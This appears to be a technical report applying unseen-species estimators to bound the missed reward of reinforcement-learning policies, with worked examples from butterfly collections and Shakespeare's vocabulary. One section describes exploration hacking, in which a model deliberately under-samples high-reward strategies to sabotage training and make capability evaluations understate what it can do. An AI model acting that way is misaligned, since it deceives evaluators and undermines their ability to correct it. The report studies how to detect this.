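# Estimating the unexplored reward of a policy with unseen-species statistics

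## What a policy earns, what it misses and what a sample can show

Unseen-species statistics estimate what a sample has missed. Ecologists use them to judge how many species remain uncaught after a season of trapping, and linguists to judge how many words an author knew but never wrote down. The estimates depend on how often the rarest items in the sample appeared. A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, which developers use to train language models through trial and reward. A model in training makes many attempts at each task, but these are only a sample of what it might do, and they may not include an approach that would have scored well. Estimating how much reward the sample missed seems to be a statistical problem, but it also matters for safety if the model leaves the approach out on purpose.

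### Learning from its own attempts

A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each possible course of action on a task. Most policies discussed here are language models. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a distribution that depends on the text so far, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers. One complete attempt, from prompt to final answer, is a *rollout*. A grader then gives the rollout a number, its *reward*. For a mathematics problem, the grader may be a program that returns 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise; for a programming task, it may run a set of tests. A policy earns the average reward of the rollouts it tends to produce.

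In *on-policy* reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, whereas in supervised learning they exist before training begins. The model samples rollouts from its current policy, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. An approach that never appears in a rollout never receives a reward, so training doesn't reinforce it directly. Training on related rollouts may still make it more likely, but the developer cannot count on that.

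Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, shows this dependence well because its arithmetic is so simple. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm, which is now a standard way to train models on problems with checkable answers. For each question GRPO samples a group of G rollouts (64 in the original work), collects their rewards R₁, …, R_G, and computes an "advantage" for each one:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

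Training then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the rewards are equal, no rollout stands out from the rest. The algorithm sets every advantage to zero, and the rewards do not move the model at all. (A separate penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself, still acts.)

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, analysed updates under right-or-wrong rewards. If k of the G attempts are right, the update points towards the right attempts and away from the wrong ones, and its size scales with √(k(G − k))/G. In a group of eight, that factor is 0.5 when four attempts are right, 0.33 when one is right, and zero when none or all are right. The probability of such a unanimous group is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the policy's chance of success on a single attempt.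 If the model solves a problem one time in twenty, about two-thirds of groups of eight are unanimous. On Big-Math, a collection of some 215,000 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the overall share of unanimous groups at 44%.

If a model solves a problem one time in a million, practically every group contains only wrong answers, and the training log shows the same flat line as for a problem the model cannot solve at all. The variant *DAPO* (2025) discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. This concentrates training on mixed groups, but it does not produce the right answer that never came up. The effect matters for safety training too. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the model learned nothing from GRPO training on 30 prompts, and the researchers had to enlarge the set to 1,000. They explain that a group of responses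 with identical rewards gives no reward-driven signal, even if every response is unsafe. Their explanation fits the result, but they did not report how many groups had identical rewards.

### Strategies as species

Counting strategies is more useful than counting distinct texts, because two long rollouts rarely match word for word and almost every text would be new. A *strategy* is a class of rollouts that count as the same approach. In terms of unseen-species statistics, each strategy is a species and each rollout is a trapped animal, while the policy determines how often each species is trapped.

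The evaluator has to decide which solutions count as the same approach, and this is difficult. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, showed annotators 80 pairs of correct solutions to mathematics problems and asked whether each pair used the same approach. Two annotators judged each pair, and they agreed on 80% of them. Light rewording could make common automatic measures of diversity place two solutions with the same approach farther apart than two with different approaches. The counts that go into an estimator therefore depend on the evaluator's judgement. When the evaluator defines classes finely, nearly every class is rare and much seems to be missing, whereas the sample soon looks complete if the classes are coarse.

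Still, the analogy has some empirical basis. In *The Model Knows Another Way*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) grouped the rollouts of small Qwen2.5 models by the models' internal activations and found a short list of recurring strategies, five of which they could reliably elicit with a plain instruction. On any one problem, the models relied heavily on a single strategy. When a first group of attempts had all failed, using extra attempts to try the best alternative strategy solved more problems than further ordinary sampling did. A training method based on this observation recovered 26% of initially unsolved problems, against 17% for GRPO. The models missed reward because they habitually favored one strategy, and there is no evidence that they were hiding anything.

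### Three quantities

It is easy to run together several things that one might mean by "what the policy misses". Some notation helps:

- p(s) is the probability that a rollout uses strategy s.
- r(s) is the average reward of rollouts that use s, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- U is the set of strategies that do not appear in a sample of n rollouts.

The *missing mass* is the total probability of everything that the sample has not turned up:

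M = Σ p(s), summed over the strategies in U.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines M in essentially this way for samples of any kind. M depends on the sample as well as the policy, and tends to shrink as the sample grows.

The *missing reward mass* weights each unseen strategy by its reward:

W = Σ p(s) r(s), summed over the strategies in U.

W is the part of the policy's present average reward that comes from strategies outside the sample. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses the special case in which "interesting" items have reward 1 and all others have reward 0, so W is the missing mass of the interesting items. Since no reward exceeds 1, W is never larger than M.

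The *forgone reward* compares what the policy earns with what it could earn:

F = max r(s) − Σ p(s) r(s).

Here the maximum and the sum both run over every strategy the model can carry out, however rarely the policy chooses it. F does not depend on the sample.

These can be far apart. Suppose, for example, that a model must speed up a slow program, and its reward is the share of the possible speed-up it achieves.

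| Strategy | Probability | Reward | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tidy the loops | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| B: store repeated results | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| C: rearrange the data | 0.049999 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| D: replace the algorithm | 0.000001 | 1.0 | 0.000001 |

The policy earns 0.245 on average. If an evaluator draws 200 rollouts, A, B and C will almost certainly all appear, C about ten times, but the chance of seeing D at all is about one in 5,000. If only D is unseen, the missing mass and the missing reward mass are both one millionth. The forgone reward is 1 − 0.245 = 0.755, about three times what the policy earns.

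Good–Turing, the best-known estimator of the missing mass, uses the fraction of the sample that consists of *singletons*, strategies seen exactly once. This sample very probably contains none, so the estimate is zero, which is wrong by only one part in a million. The estimators are working correctly, but M and W describe what the policy would find if it kept sampling as it does now, whereas F depends on what would happen if it behaved differently.

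The missing mass and the missing reward mass can also be large when the forgone reward is zero. If a policy spreads its rollouts evenly over 1,000 strategies, each with a reward of 0.9, and nothing better is available, it forgoes no reward. After 200 rollouts, however, the expected missing mass is still about 0.82 and the expected missing reward mass about 0.74.

To get from W to F, an evaluator also needs a lower bound on how often the policy uses each available strategy, which the sample does not supply. If the best strategy s is unseen, its contribution p(s) r(s) is part of W, so its reward is at most W/p(s). If the policy were guaranteed to use every available strategy at least 1% of the time, a missing reward mass of 0.002 would cap the reward of any unseen strategy at 0.2. Without such a guarantee, the cap is useless. For strategy D, it is exactly 1.

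A sample can put an upper limit on the probability of success. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard calculation. If n independent rollouts contain no success, then with 95% confidence the policy's chance of success per rollout is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. That is about 0.037% for 8,192 rollouts and about 1.5% for the 200 in the example. Independent here means that every draw comes from the same fixed distribution and is unaffected by earlier draws. Wu and colleagues also point out that a language model gives every finite text some positive probability, unless the sampling procedure cuts off unlikely tokens. Saying that a policy never samples a text therefore usually means that it samples it far less than once in n rollouts.

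Their measurements show that ordinary training can move strategies in and out of reach in this sense. On a puzzle about counting legs, a model trained with reinforcement learning answered 28% of questions correctly with one attempt, compared with 4% for the model it started from. With 1,024 attempts per question, the starting model solved 40% and the trained one only 30%. Training raised the policy's reward but put some correct answers out of reach of even a large sample.

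### When the gap is deliberate

A model might also keep a good strategy rare to make training fail. This is a form of *exploration hacking*, in which a model strategically alters what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines the behaviour formally in terms of target rollouts, which are those that a policy of the kind the developer hopes for would produce with high probability. The first condition, systematic under-sampling, is that on a non-negligible part of the training prompts, the model produces target rollouts so rarely that training has almost nothing to reinforce. The second, latent capability, is that the model could produce them. As a sign of this, Jang and colleagues accept either a prompt of similar meaning on which target rollouts appear with substantial probability, or a small change to the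 model's weights after which they appear.

Neither condition requires intent, and honest models can come close to meeting both. The models that Cui and colleagues studied, for example, neglected useful strategies until a short instruction brought them out. The word "strategically" in the informal definition separates such models from those that meet the conditions deliberately, but counting rollouts does not measure motives. Jang and colleagues present their two signs of latent capability as heuristics and invite better ones.

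A bound on forgone reward could also detect only some of the behaviours in their taxonomy. The forgone reward is large when a model avoids high-reward behaviour entirely, so that its reward curve stays flat, and when it lets the reward rise but then holds it well below the best available. But a model may also earn close to the full reward while exploring only those high-reward rollouts that preserve its own preferences. The forgone reward is then near zero, so even a perfect estimate of it would not reveal this behaviour.

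Evaluators care because they use reinforcement learning to find out what a model can do at its worst, and they treat a run that fails to bring out a dangerous skill as evidence that the model lacks it. Hubinger (2023) explains in *When can we trust model evaluations?* that a model merely asked to do a task can fail deliberately if it recognises the test. Training the model on the task first should remove deliberate failure, which earns little reward, but only if the model sometimes succeeds during training, because training can only reward a success that occurs. Hubinger's example is a model that is able to rent cloud servers and train other models on them. If it never does so in the test environment, the evaluation wrongly finds the ability absent. Hubinger therefore names "no exploration hacking" as the key assumption of evaluations that fine-tune with reinforcement learning.

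Human demonstrations would avoid the problem, because supervised training does not depend on what the model tries. But evaluators use reinforcement learning for tasks that they can grade but cannot demonstrate. Hubinger suggests having people demonstrate weak versions of the task, then using reinforcement learning. This works only if the model has trouble distinguishing the cases people could have demonstrated from those they could not.

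This leaves an evaluator with a flat reward curve, a set of rollouts and two possible explanations, that the model cannot do better or that it will not. Can the frequencies of the rare strategies in those rollouts put a limit on the reward the policy misses, and does that limit still hold if the policy is working against the evaluator? Searches of the preprint literature in December 2026 found no published test of unseen-species estimators against exploration hacking. The countermeasures that Jang and colleagues tried were monitors that read the model's output, random noise in its weights, and supervised training on good examples. The closest work has other aims. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many theorems a language model knows beyond those it has named. Cui and colleagues predict how much probability lies on strategies missing from a group of rollouts and use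 this to guide the model's next attempts, but their model has no reason to resist.

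## Malayan butterflies and Shakespeare's words: how the estimators work

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet came home from two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return expedition could expect to find (Eriksson, 2026, *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*). The collection held 9,031 butterflies from 620 species, according to R Documentation's notes on *corbet*, a data set for the statistical software R. Many of the species were rare, with 118 represented by a single specimen and 74 by two (Fisher, Corbet and Williams, 1943, *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals*).

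Three decades later, in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, the Stanford University statisticians Efron and Thisted (1976) similarly asked how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. They treated his known works as a sample of 884,647 words. They counted each distinct arrangement of letters as a different word, so "girl" and "girls" are two species. By this definition, the works contain 31,534 distinct words. The table gives the frequency counts f₁ to f₁₀ for both cases.

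| Times seen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly species | 118 | 74 | 44 | 24 | 29 | 22 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 15 |
| Shakespeare's words | 14,376 | 4,343 | 2,292 | 1,463 | 1,043 | 837 | 638 | 519 | 430 | 364 |

A species that turns up once in a long sample could easily have been missed. The collector has probably missed other, similarly rare species if many turned up only once, but very little if every species turned up dozens of times. The estimators below make this reasoning exact using only the frequency counts, regardless of which species is which.

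Fisher himself fitted a curve. Corbet had noticed that the number of species with n specimens was roughly proportional to 1/n, and Fisher refined this into the series f₁(1 + x/2 + x²/3 + …), where x is slightly below 1. The fit was good but not perfect. For the Malayan butterflies, the curve gives 135 singletons, while Corbet had found 118. The curve also implies that new species would keep appearing for ever. Fisher knew this could not be literally true, since the number of wild species is finite, and treated the curve as a good description of a world in which very many species are very rare.

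### The chance that the next item is new

I. J. Good published the Good–Turing estimator of the missing mass in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre, as Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues describe in *Besting Good—Turing* (2025). It needs only the number of singletons:

missing mass ≈ f₁/n.

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, derives the Good-Turing estimator by leaving out one observation at a time. The expected missing mass after n draws is the probability that draw n + 1 would produce a new species. To estimate it, Hsu treats each existing draw in turn as the last and checks whether its species occurs among the other n − 1. The species is absent from them only if it was seen exactly once, so the share of draws that would have been new is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of species seen once.

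Suppose ten rollouts use strategy A six times, B twice, and C and D once each. If we set aside any one rollout, its strategy still appears among the other nine unless it is C or D. That is true of two of the ten rollouts, so the estimated missing mass is 2/10.

Each check compares a draw with n − 1 others, not with n, so the estimate is right on average for a sample one draw smaller than the real one. For the full sample it is slightly too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *How Much Is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, worked out the difference exactly. With each count replaced by its expected value, the expected missing mass is

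f₁/n − f₂/C(n, 2) + f₃/C(n, 3) − …,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws from n. A remainder also depends on the unknown distribution, but it shrinks exponentially as n grows. Good–Turing keeps the first term and drops the rest. On the Shakespeare counts the second term is about one part in 90 million, so nothing is lost by ignoring it.

The Good–Turing estimate for Shakespeare is 14,376/884,647, or 1.6%, so if he had kept writing in the same way, about one word in 62 would have been new. For Corbet's butterflies, it is 118/9,031, or 1.3%. This is probably too high, because Corbet did not take every specimen of a species after the first 24. He therefore encountered more than 9,031 butterflies, but this did not affect the number of species seen only once.

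### What a further sample would add

Corbet asked how many new species a second expedition would find, not whether the next butterfly would be new. Let t be the size of the further sample as a multiple of the first, so t = 1 means another two years of trapping. Good and G. H. Toulmin published an estimator for the number of new species in 1956, and Efron and Thisted gave a short derivation of it.

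Assume that specimens of each species arrive at random at a constant average rate, and write λ for the number of specimens that the first expedition would catch on average. A species then has probability e^(−λ) of escaping the first expedition, and probability 1 − e^(−λt) of turning up in the second. The expected number of new species is the sum, over all species, of

e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λt)).

The rates λ are unknown. But the bracket can be written as a series, λt − (λt)²/2! + (λt)³/3! − …, and the sum of e^(−λ)λˣ/x! over all species is exactly the expected number of species seen x times. The unknown rates therefore drop out of the formula, leaving

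new species ≈ f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − f₄t⁴ + ….

For t = 1 this is the alternating sum of the counts. Corbet's counts of species with 1 to 24 specimens give 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75. This answer is usually attributed to Fisher, although it appears in neither his nor Corbet's part of the 1943 paper. We can leave out the 119 species with more than 24 specimens, because the first expedition had practically no chance of missing any species that common.

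Eriksson gives a variance formula for forecasts like the 75 new species above. The variance is the sum of the squared coefficients applied to each observed species, plus the forecast itself. For Corbet's counts, this report calculates a variance of 501 + 75 = 576, and so a standard error of 24. A 95% interval for the second expedition would run from about 28 to 122 new species, which is wide but would still help someone decide whether to go.

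The Shakespeare sample is much larger, so its forecast is more precise. Efron and Thisted estimate that another 884,647 words of Shakespeare would contain 11,430 words that are not in the known works, with a standard error of 178.

When t is very small, only the first term matters. For m further draws, t is m/n, so the forecast is m × f₁/n, which is the Good–Turing estimate multiplied by the number of draws. Eriksson proves that when t is at most 1, meaning the further sample is no larger than the first, the worst-case squared error of Good–Toulmin is within a factor of two of what any estimator could achieve, so there is little to gain from a better estimator in that range.

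### Looking further ahead

The series fails when the further sample is larger than the first. Each count fₓ has some random error, which the formula multiplies by tˣ. At t = 1 the error stays the same size. At t = 2 the count of words seen ten times is multiplied by 1,024, so a chance error of 19 words in f₁₀ (roughly what you would expect for a count of 364) shifts the estimate by almost 20,000 words. Later terms multiply errors by even more, and because the signs alternate, the running total swings back and forth by increasing amounts.

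C. B. Williams's part of the 1943 paper makes it possible to watch this happen in a case where the answer is known. A light trap at Rothamsted Experimental Station in England caught 15,609 moths of 240 species over four years, but only 176 species in an average year. An average year therefore missed about 64 species that the other three years supplied. In that average year 39.75 species appeared once, 20.25 twice, 16 three times, and 8.75 each four and five times. New arithmetic with t = 3 gives running totals of 119, −63, 369, −340 and 1,787 after the first five terms. (The yearly catches ranged from 1,977 to 6,817 moths, so the years were not really equal samples, but that is not what causes the swings.)

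The usual remedy is to smooth the series. Efron and Thisted, following a suggestion of Good and Toulmin, stop the series at a random point and average over the possible stopping points, so that later terms count for less. They multiply the x-th term by the probability of at least x successes in nine trials, each with a success probability of 1/(1 + t). For t = 10, this reduces the coefficient of f₉ from a billion to 0.424. For the moths, the same method gives a forecast of about 105 new species in the other three years, with a standard error of nearly 80 for a single year's catch. The true figure of 64 is well within the error, but the error is too large for the estimate to be much use.

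Smoothing reduces random error but adds bias. For a further sample ten times the size of Shakespeare's works, the estimate using nine terms is 45,188 new words, with a standard error of 3,994, but it could be systematically low by more than four times the number of words already seen. Using nineteen terms reduces the possible bias but raises the standard error to 702,566.

Alon Orlitsky, Ananda Theertha Suresh and Yihong Wu later studied a family of smoothed estimators and established how far ahead any method can predict without assumptions about the distribution. According to Eriksson, a suitably scaled squared error shrinks like n^(−1/t), and no estimator can do better than n^(−c/t) for some constant c. The workable range of t therefore grows only as the logarithm of the sample size. Doubling t at the same accuracy requires squaring the number of draws, so if 1,000 draws were enough for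 t = 3, a million would be needed for t = 6. Eriksson's own estimator for this range uses numerically optimised coefficients. It has much better worst-case guarantees than the standard smoothed version and improves on it mainly in data with many rare species, but its workable range still grows only logarithmically.

Forecasting beyond that requires an assumption about the unseen species. One option is to assume that the rates λ follow a gamma distribution. This gives a more general curve, from which Fisher derived the one fitted to the butterflies. It matches the Shakespeare counts closely, but with the best-fitting parameters it implies an infinite vocabulary. Efron and Thisted remark that the data "agree very well with a model we know must ultimately fail". Eriksson discusses another assumption, that the rare species follow a power law. If S is the number of species seen so far, the forecast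 number of new species is S × ((1 + t)^α − 1), with α estimated by f₁/S, the share of observed species that are singletons. For Shakespeare, α is 0.456.

Efron and Thisted also used linear programming to find the fewest and the most new words consistent with the data. They considered every distribution of word frequencies that fit the first nine counts, and the total of the rest, to within about one standard deviation. The table compares the results; the power-law figures are new calculations from the published counts.

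| New words expected | As much text again (t = 1) | Ten times as much (t = 10) | Unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good–Toulmin | 11,430 | unusable | unusable |
| Smoothed, nine terms | 11,441 | 45,188 | – |
| Fisher's general curve | 11,483 | 57,704 | infinite |
| Power law | about 11,700 | about 62,600 | infinite |
| Fewest that fit the counts | 11,205 | 34,640 | 35,554 |
| Most that fit the counts | 11,732 | 86,600 | infinite |

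At t = 1 the methods give similar estimates. At t = 10 the highest estimate is 2.5 times the lowest, although every distribution behind them fits Shakespeare's known writing well. The estimates in that column therefore depend more on the assumed distribution than on the plays.

### How many species there are in all

The quantity in the last column of the table can be bounded from below but not from above. To explain why, Efron and Thisted imagine that Shakespeare also knew a million extra words, each so rare that it would appear on average once in a million times the length of the known works. We would expect only about one of these words to appear in the known works, so the frequency counts would look the same with or without them. The same argument works for a billion words that are rarer still. No sample of any size can therefore rule out a vast number of unseen species, and an upper bound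 is possible only if we know in advance that no species is rarer than some limit.

A lower bound is possible because singletons and doubletons (species seen exactly twice) constrain how few unseen species there can be. The simplest such bound is the one that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984. In the notation above, the expected numbers of species seen zero times, once and twice are sums over all species:

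- unseen: f₀ = Σ e^(−λ)
- seen once: f₁ = Σ λe^(−λ)
- seen twice: f₂ = Σ λ²e^(−λ)/2

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, implies that the square of the middle sum is no larger than the product of Σ e^(−λ) and Σ λ²e^(−λ). The first of these sums is f₀ and the other is 2f₂. Hence f₁² ≤ f₀ × 2f₂, or

f₀ ≥ f₁²/(2f₂).

The two sides are equal when all species are equally common. The more unequal the species, the further the true number lies above the bound. (The inequality holds for expected counts. Using the counts from one sample introduces random error, so the computed figure can sometimes exceed the truth.)

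On Corbet's counts, the lower bound is 118²/(2 × 74), or about 94 unseen butterfly species. On Shakespeare's, it is 14,376²/(2 × 4,343), or about 23,800 unused words. Efron and Thisted's linear programme uses more of the counts and raises the lower bound to 35,554, or to 30,845 if the fit may be off by two standard deviations. They conclude that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words beyond those in the works. Methods that aim for a single figure are much less stable. A capture–recapture analysis in Significance's *Words, words, words* compares the vocabularies of several plays, and its estimates of the whole vocabulary range from about 10,000 to 79,000 words depending on which plays are included.

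### A ceiling on the missing mass

The million imaginary words that make the size of the vocabulary impossible to bound have almost no effect on the missing mass, because together they would account for about one word in 884,647. It is therefore possible to put an upper limit on the missing mass even when the number of species has no known limit, which makes the missing mass the more promising quantity for an evaluator who wants a guarantee.

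The key result comes from David McAllester and Luis Ortiz, who proved in 2003 that the missing mass M rarely exceeds its own expected value by much. For n independent draws from any fixed distribution, and any ε above zero,

P(M ≥ E[M] + ε) ≤ e^(−nε²),

where E[M] is the expected missing mass for samples of that size. The inequality does not depend on how many species there are or how common each one is.

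It can't be used by itself, since E[M] is unknown, but Good–Turing supplies an estimate of it. Replacing one draw with another changes the number of singletons by at most two. A standard inequality for quantities that depend only slightly on each draw, due to Colin McDiarmid, then shows that f₁/n falls below its average by ε or more with probability at most e^(−nε²/2). Its average is at least E[M], as the leave-one-out argument showed. Allowing a 2.5% chance of failure for each of the two inequalities and adding the margins gives a limit that holds with 95% confidence:

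M ≤ f₁/n + 4.64/√n.

For a sample the size of Shakespeare's works, the margin is 0.5 percentage points, so the limit is 2.1%, against an estimate of 1.6%. For Corbet's 9,031 butterflies, the margin is 4.9 points and the limit is 6.2%. Writers and butterfly collectors don't draw independently, so these figures illustrate the formula but are not guarantees for either case. The formula is also very cautious because it has to cover the worst possible distribution. If the number of singletons in Shakespeare varies like an ordinary random count, its standard error is about 120 words, or 0.014 percentage points of the missing mass, far less than the 0.5-point margin. Because the formula assumes nothing about the species, its margin is wide in small samples, and reducing it to one percentage point takes about 215,000 draws.

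An absolute limit of this kind doesn't help distinguish a very small missing mass from an extremely small one. In the earlier program-optimising example, 200 rollouts would almost certainly miss strategy D whether its probability were one in a million, as in that example, or one in a billion. The samples would look the same in both cases, so no single estimate could be within, say, 50% of both values.

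Elchanan Mossel and Mesrob Ohannessian proved the stronger result that for any estimator, there is some distribution on which the relative error does not shrink to zero, however long the sampling goes on. A longer sample would eventually contain D, but the missing mass also shrinks as the sample grows, and for some distributions the estimator's error never becomes negligible relative to it. Avoiding this requires an assumption about the distribution, for instance that it has a heavy tail, with so many rare species that new singletons keep arriving. Shakespeare's vocabulary seems to fit this assumption, but a policy does not fit it if it uses three strategies nearly all the time and a fourth almost never.

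### Improvements on Good–Turing

The Good–Turing estimator is more than seventy years old, and statisticians have recently found ways to improve on it. Lee and Böhme found that keeping every term of their exact series almost removes the bias but makes the variance too high for practical use. The expected missing mass can also be written in many equivalent ways using counts from the sample and its sub-samples, and each suggests a different estimator. Lee and Böhme searched for the one with the smallest expected squared error on the data at hand, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates candidates and keeps the best. The estimators it found had about 80% of Good–Turing's squared error on average, and beat it in over 93% of runs when there were at least as many draws as classes. To score the candidates, the search first needs an estimate of the distribution, which it makes using Good–Turing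 and Chao's estimator.

Han and colleagues consider the broader task of estimating the probability of every item, seen or unseen. Their method finds the distribution of rates that makes the observed counts most likely, then uses it to adjust each item's probability. They judge an estimator by its regret, which is how much worse it does in the worst case than an ideal estimator given the full list of probabilities but not which item has which. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret of their method falls as n^(−2/3), the best possible rate, while that of a common form of Good–Turing falls no faster than n^(−1/2). Their method also did better in experiments on English text and on surnames from the US census.

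These gains are real but small for the problem of a missed strategy, where the assumptions behind the counts matter much more. A 20% cut in squared error is about a 10% cut in the typical error. No refinement can get around the impossibility results, because two distributions that produce the same counts will always produce the same estimate.

### What has to be true of the sample

All these methods assume that the draws are independent, that they come from a fixed distribution, and that the counter can tell the species apart. An unusual opportunity to test the methods on new material came in 1985, after the Shakespeare scholar Gary Taylor found a poem attributed to Shakespeare in Oxford's Bodleian Library. Literary critics were divided about the poem, and Edward Tayler of Columbia University called it "a clunker" in *Shall I Die?*, a Time article from the height of the dispute.

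Thisted and Efron compared the poem with the forecast from their earlier work. *Shakespear's New Poem* (2021), a statistics tutorial, reproduces their tables. The poem has 429 words, 258 of them distinct. If Shakespeare wrote it, the expected number of words that appear nowhere in the known works is 6.97, which is 429 times the Good–Turing estimate. The poem has nine. It also has seven words that appear exactly once in the known works, compared with a forecast of 4.21. For all words with fewer than a hundred previous uses, the count is 118 and the forecast was 95, a larger excess than chance would usually produce. Overall, Thisted and Efron judged that the poem fitted Shakespeare's usage about as well as four undisputed poems did.

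The forecast of new words was close, but that is weak evidence about who wrote the poem. A poem by Ben Jonson had eight new words against a forecast of 7.14, and one by Christopher Marlowe had ten against 10.12, so this test would not have distinguished either from Shakespeare's work. One of the undisputed Shakespeare poems had 14 against 7.89. With counts this small, only a large mismatch is noticeable, and of the three poems by other poets, only John Donne's had one, with 17 against 8.06. Thisted and Efron had more confidence in a separate test of how the mismatch changes from rarer to more common words.

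Valenza (1991), in *Are the Thisted-Efron authorship tests valid?*, later found a problem with the assumption of a fixed distribution. He ran the tests on simulated texts that met the assumptions and then on real ones. Shakespeare's plays were consistent with each other, but his poems were not consistent with his plays, and Marlowe's plays were not consistent with each other. Efron and Thisted had warned in 1976 that the existing sample has to be typical of the new one, and that they would not expect their forecast to hold if the newly discovered Shakespeare consisted entirely of business letters. The existing sample has nearly 900,000 words, but its size doesn't make plays and poems a suitable sample for predicting the vocabulary of a letter.

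Independence can also fail because butterflies of one species tend to gather in the same places, so a collector who catches one is likely to catch several more the same day. Eriksson therefore treats the day, not the butterfly, as the independent unit. Under this model, the Good–Toulmin forecast is still right on average, but its error grows. The increase is usually small but can be severe if many species are always seen together. In Eriksson's extreme case, all the animals live in one cave, so an expedition finds either every species or none.

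Telling species apart takes judgement, even for printed words. Eric Sams and Robert Matthews discussed this in *On the use of Thisted & Efron's technique to determine authorship*, an unpublished draft from about 1986 that Matthews later said contained major errors. In one of its examples, Thisted and Efron counted "passed" in the poem as a word that Shakespeare used three times, but the metre calls for the one-syllable "pass'd", which appears 45 times in the works. Another edition of the poem has ten new words, not nine. Such mistakes matter most for the rarest items, because splitting one species into two variants tends to create singletons. If a tenth of Shakespeare's singletons were really variant spellings of other words, removing them would lower the Good–Turing estimate by 10% and Chao's bound, which squares the number of singletons, by about 19%. An evaluator who sorts rollouts into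 strategies has no concordance and can expect more of these errors.

The most serious failure can't be detected from the counts. Corbet mentions that collections from forested equatorial islands are usually poor in species that fly at twilight. If a collector trapped only by day until no singletons were left, the estimated missing mass would be zero. That would be about right for further daytime trapping, but it would not show how many species fly at dusk, and more daytime trapping would not show this either.

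## One policy, 1,000 rollouts: from unseen strategies to unseen reward

Suppose a policy samples honestly and the estimators' assumptions all hold. The policy produces 1,000 independent rollouts on a single task, its probabilities stay fixed because the developer has paused training, and the evaluator can reliably sort the rollouts into strategies. If the estimators fall short here, the sampler's behaviour is not the cause.

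The example and its arithmetic do not come from any published study. One common strategy, which earns a reward of 0.40, accounts for a third of the rollouts. Every other strategy in the sample earns 0.25, so the average reward is 0.30. Twenty strategies appear exactly once and ten exactly twice. The maximum reward the grader can give is 1.

The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 20/1,000, or 0.02, so about one in 50 further rollouts would use a new strategy. Chao's bound is 20²/(2 × 10) = 20, so at least 20 strategies are probably unseen. Neither figure depends on the rewards, so both would be the same even if all the rare strategies were worthless.

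### Weighting the singletons by reward

To estimate the missing reward mass, the evaluator can add up the rewards of the singleton rollouts, instead of counting them, and divide by n:

missing reward mass ≈ (sum of the singletons' rewards)/n.

Here that is 20 × 0.25/1,000 = 0.005, so strategies outside the sample contribute about 0.005 to the policy's average reward of 0.30, or less than 2%.

The proof follows the leave-one-out argument that Hsu gives for the missing mass, with the reward carried along. Consider any one rollout. It contributes its reward to the sum if no other rollout uses the same strategy, and nothing otherwise. The chance that it uses strategy s is p(s), the chance that the other n − 1 rollouts all avoid s is (1 − p(s))^(n−1), and the average reward for using s is r(s). Its expected contribution is therefore

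Σ p(s) r(s) (1 − p(s))^(n−1), summed over all strategies.

This is the same for every rollout, so averaging the n contributions leaves it unchanged. In a sample of n − 1 rollouts, strategy s is absent with probability (1 − p(s))^(n−1), and when absent it adds p(s) r(s) to the missing reward mass. Summing over strategies gives the same expression, so the estimator's expectation is exactly the expected missing reward mass after n − 1 rollouts.

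If every reward is 1, the formula reduces to Good–Turing. Noise in the grading doesn't change the estimate on average, because the proof uses only the mean reward of each strategy. But the reward of one rollout must not depend on the others, so an evaluator should use the raw rewards rather than GRPO's advantages, which compare each rollout with the rest of its group.

Like Good–Turing, the estimator is biased slightly upward for the full sample. Weighting the second term of Lee and Böhme's series by reward gives a bias of about 0.25 × 10/499,500, or five millionths, which is too small to matter here.

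### How far off the estimate could be

Random error matters much more. The two-sided confidence bound in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* has a margin of 0.16 for 1,000 draws, eight times the estimated missing mass. This gives a 95% limit on the missing mass of about 0.18. (The one-sided version used for Corbet's butterflies gives a limit of 0.17.) The 0.18 limit also applies to the missing reward mass, where it is 36 times the estimate. Cutting the margin to 0.005 would take about a million rollouts.

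The rewards allow a tighter limit. No rollout scored above 0.40, so by the rule of 3/n the policy's chance of doing so is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Strategies that score above 0.40 can therefore add at most 0.003 to the missing reward mass. The remaining unseen strategies score at most 0.40 each and have a total probability of at most 0.18, so they add at most 0.072. The missing reward mass is therefore at most 0.075, with at least 90% confidence that both probability limits hold.

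As with Shakespeare's words, the likely error is far smaller than these worst-case limits. If the strategies' counts vary like ordinary independent random counts, the standard error of the missing mass is √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, or 0.006. The same calculation with each strategy weighted by its squared reward gives a standard error of 0.0016 for the missing reward mass. An evaluator who can accept this approximation instead of a guarantee could report a missing reward mass of 0.005, give or take 0.003.

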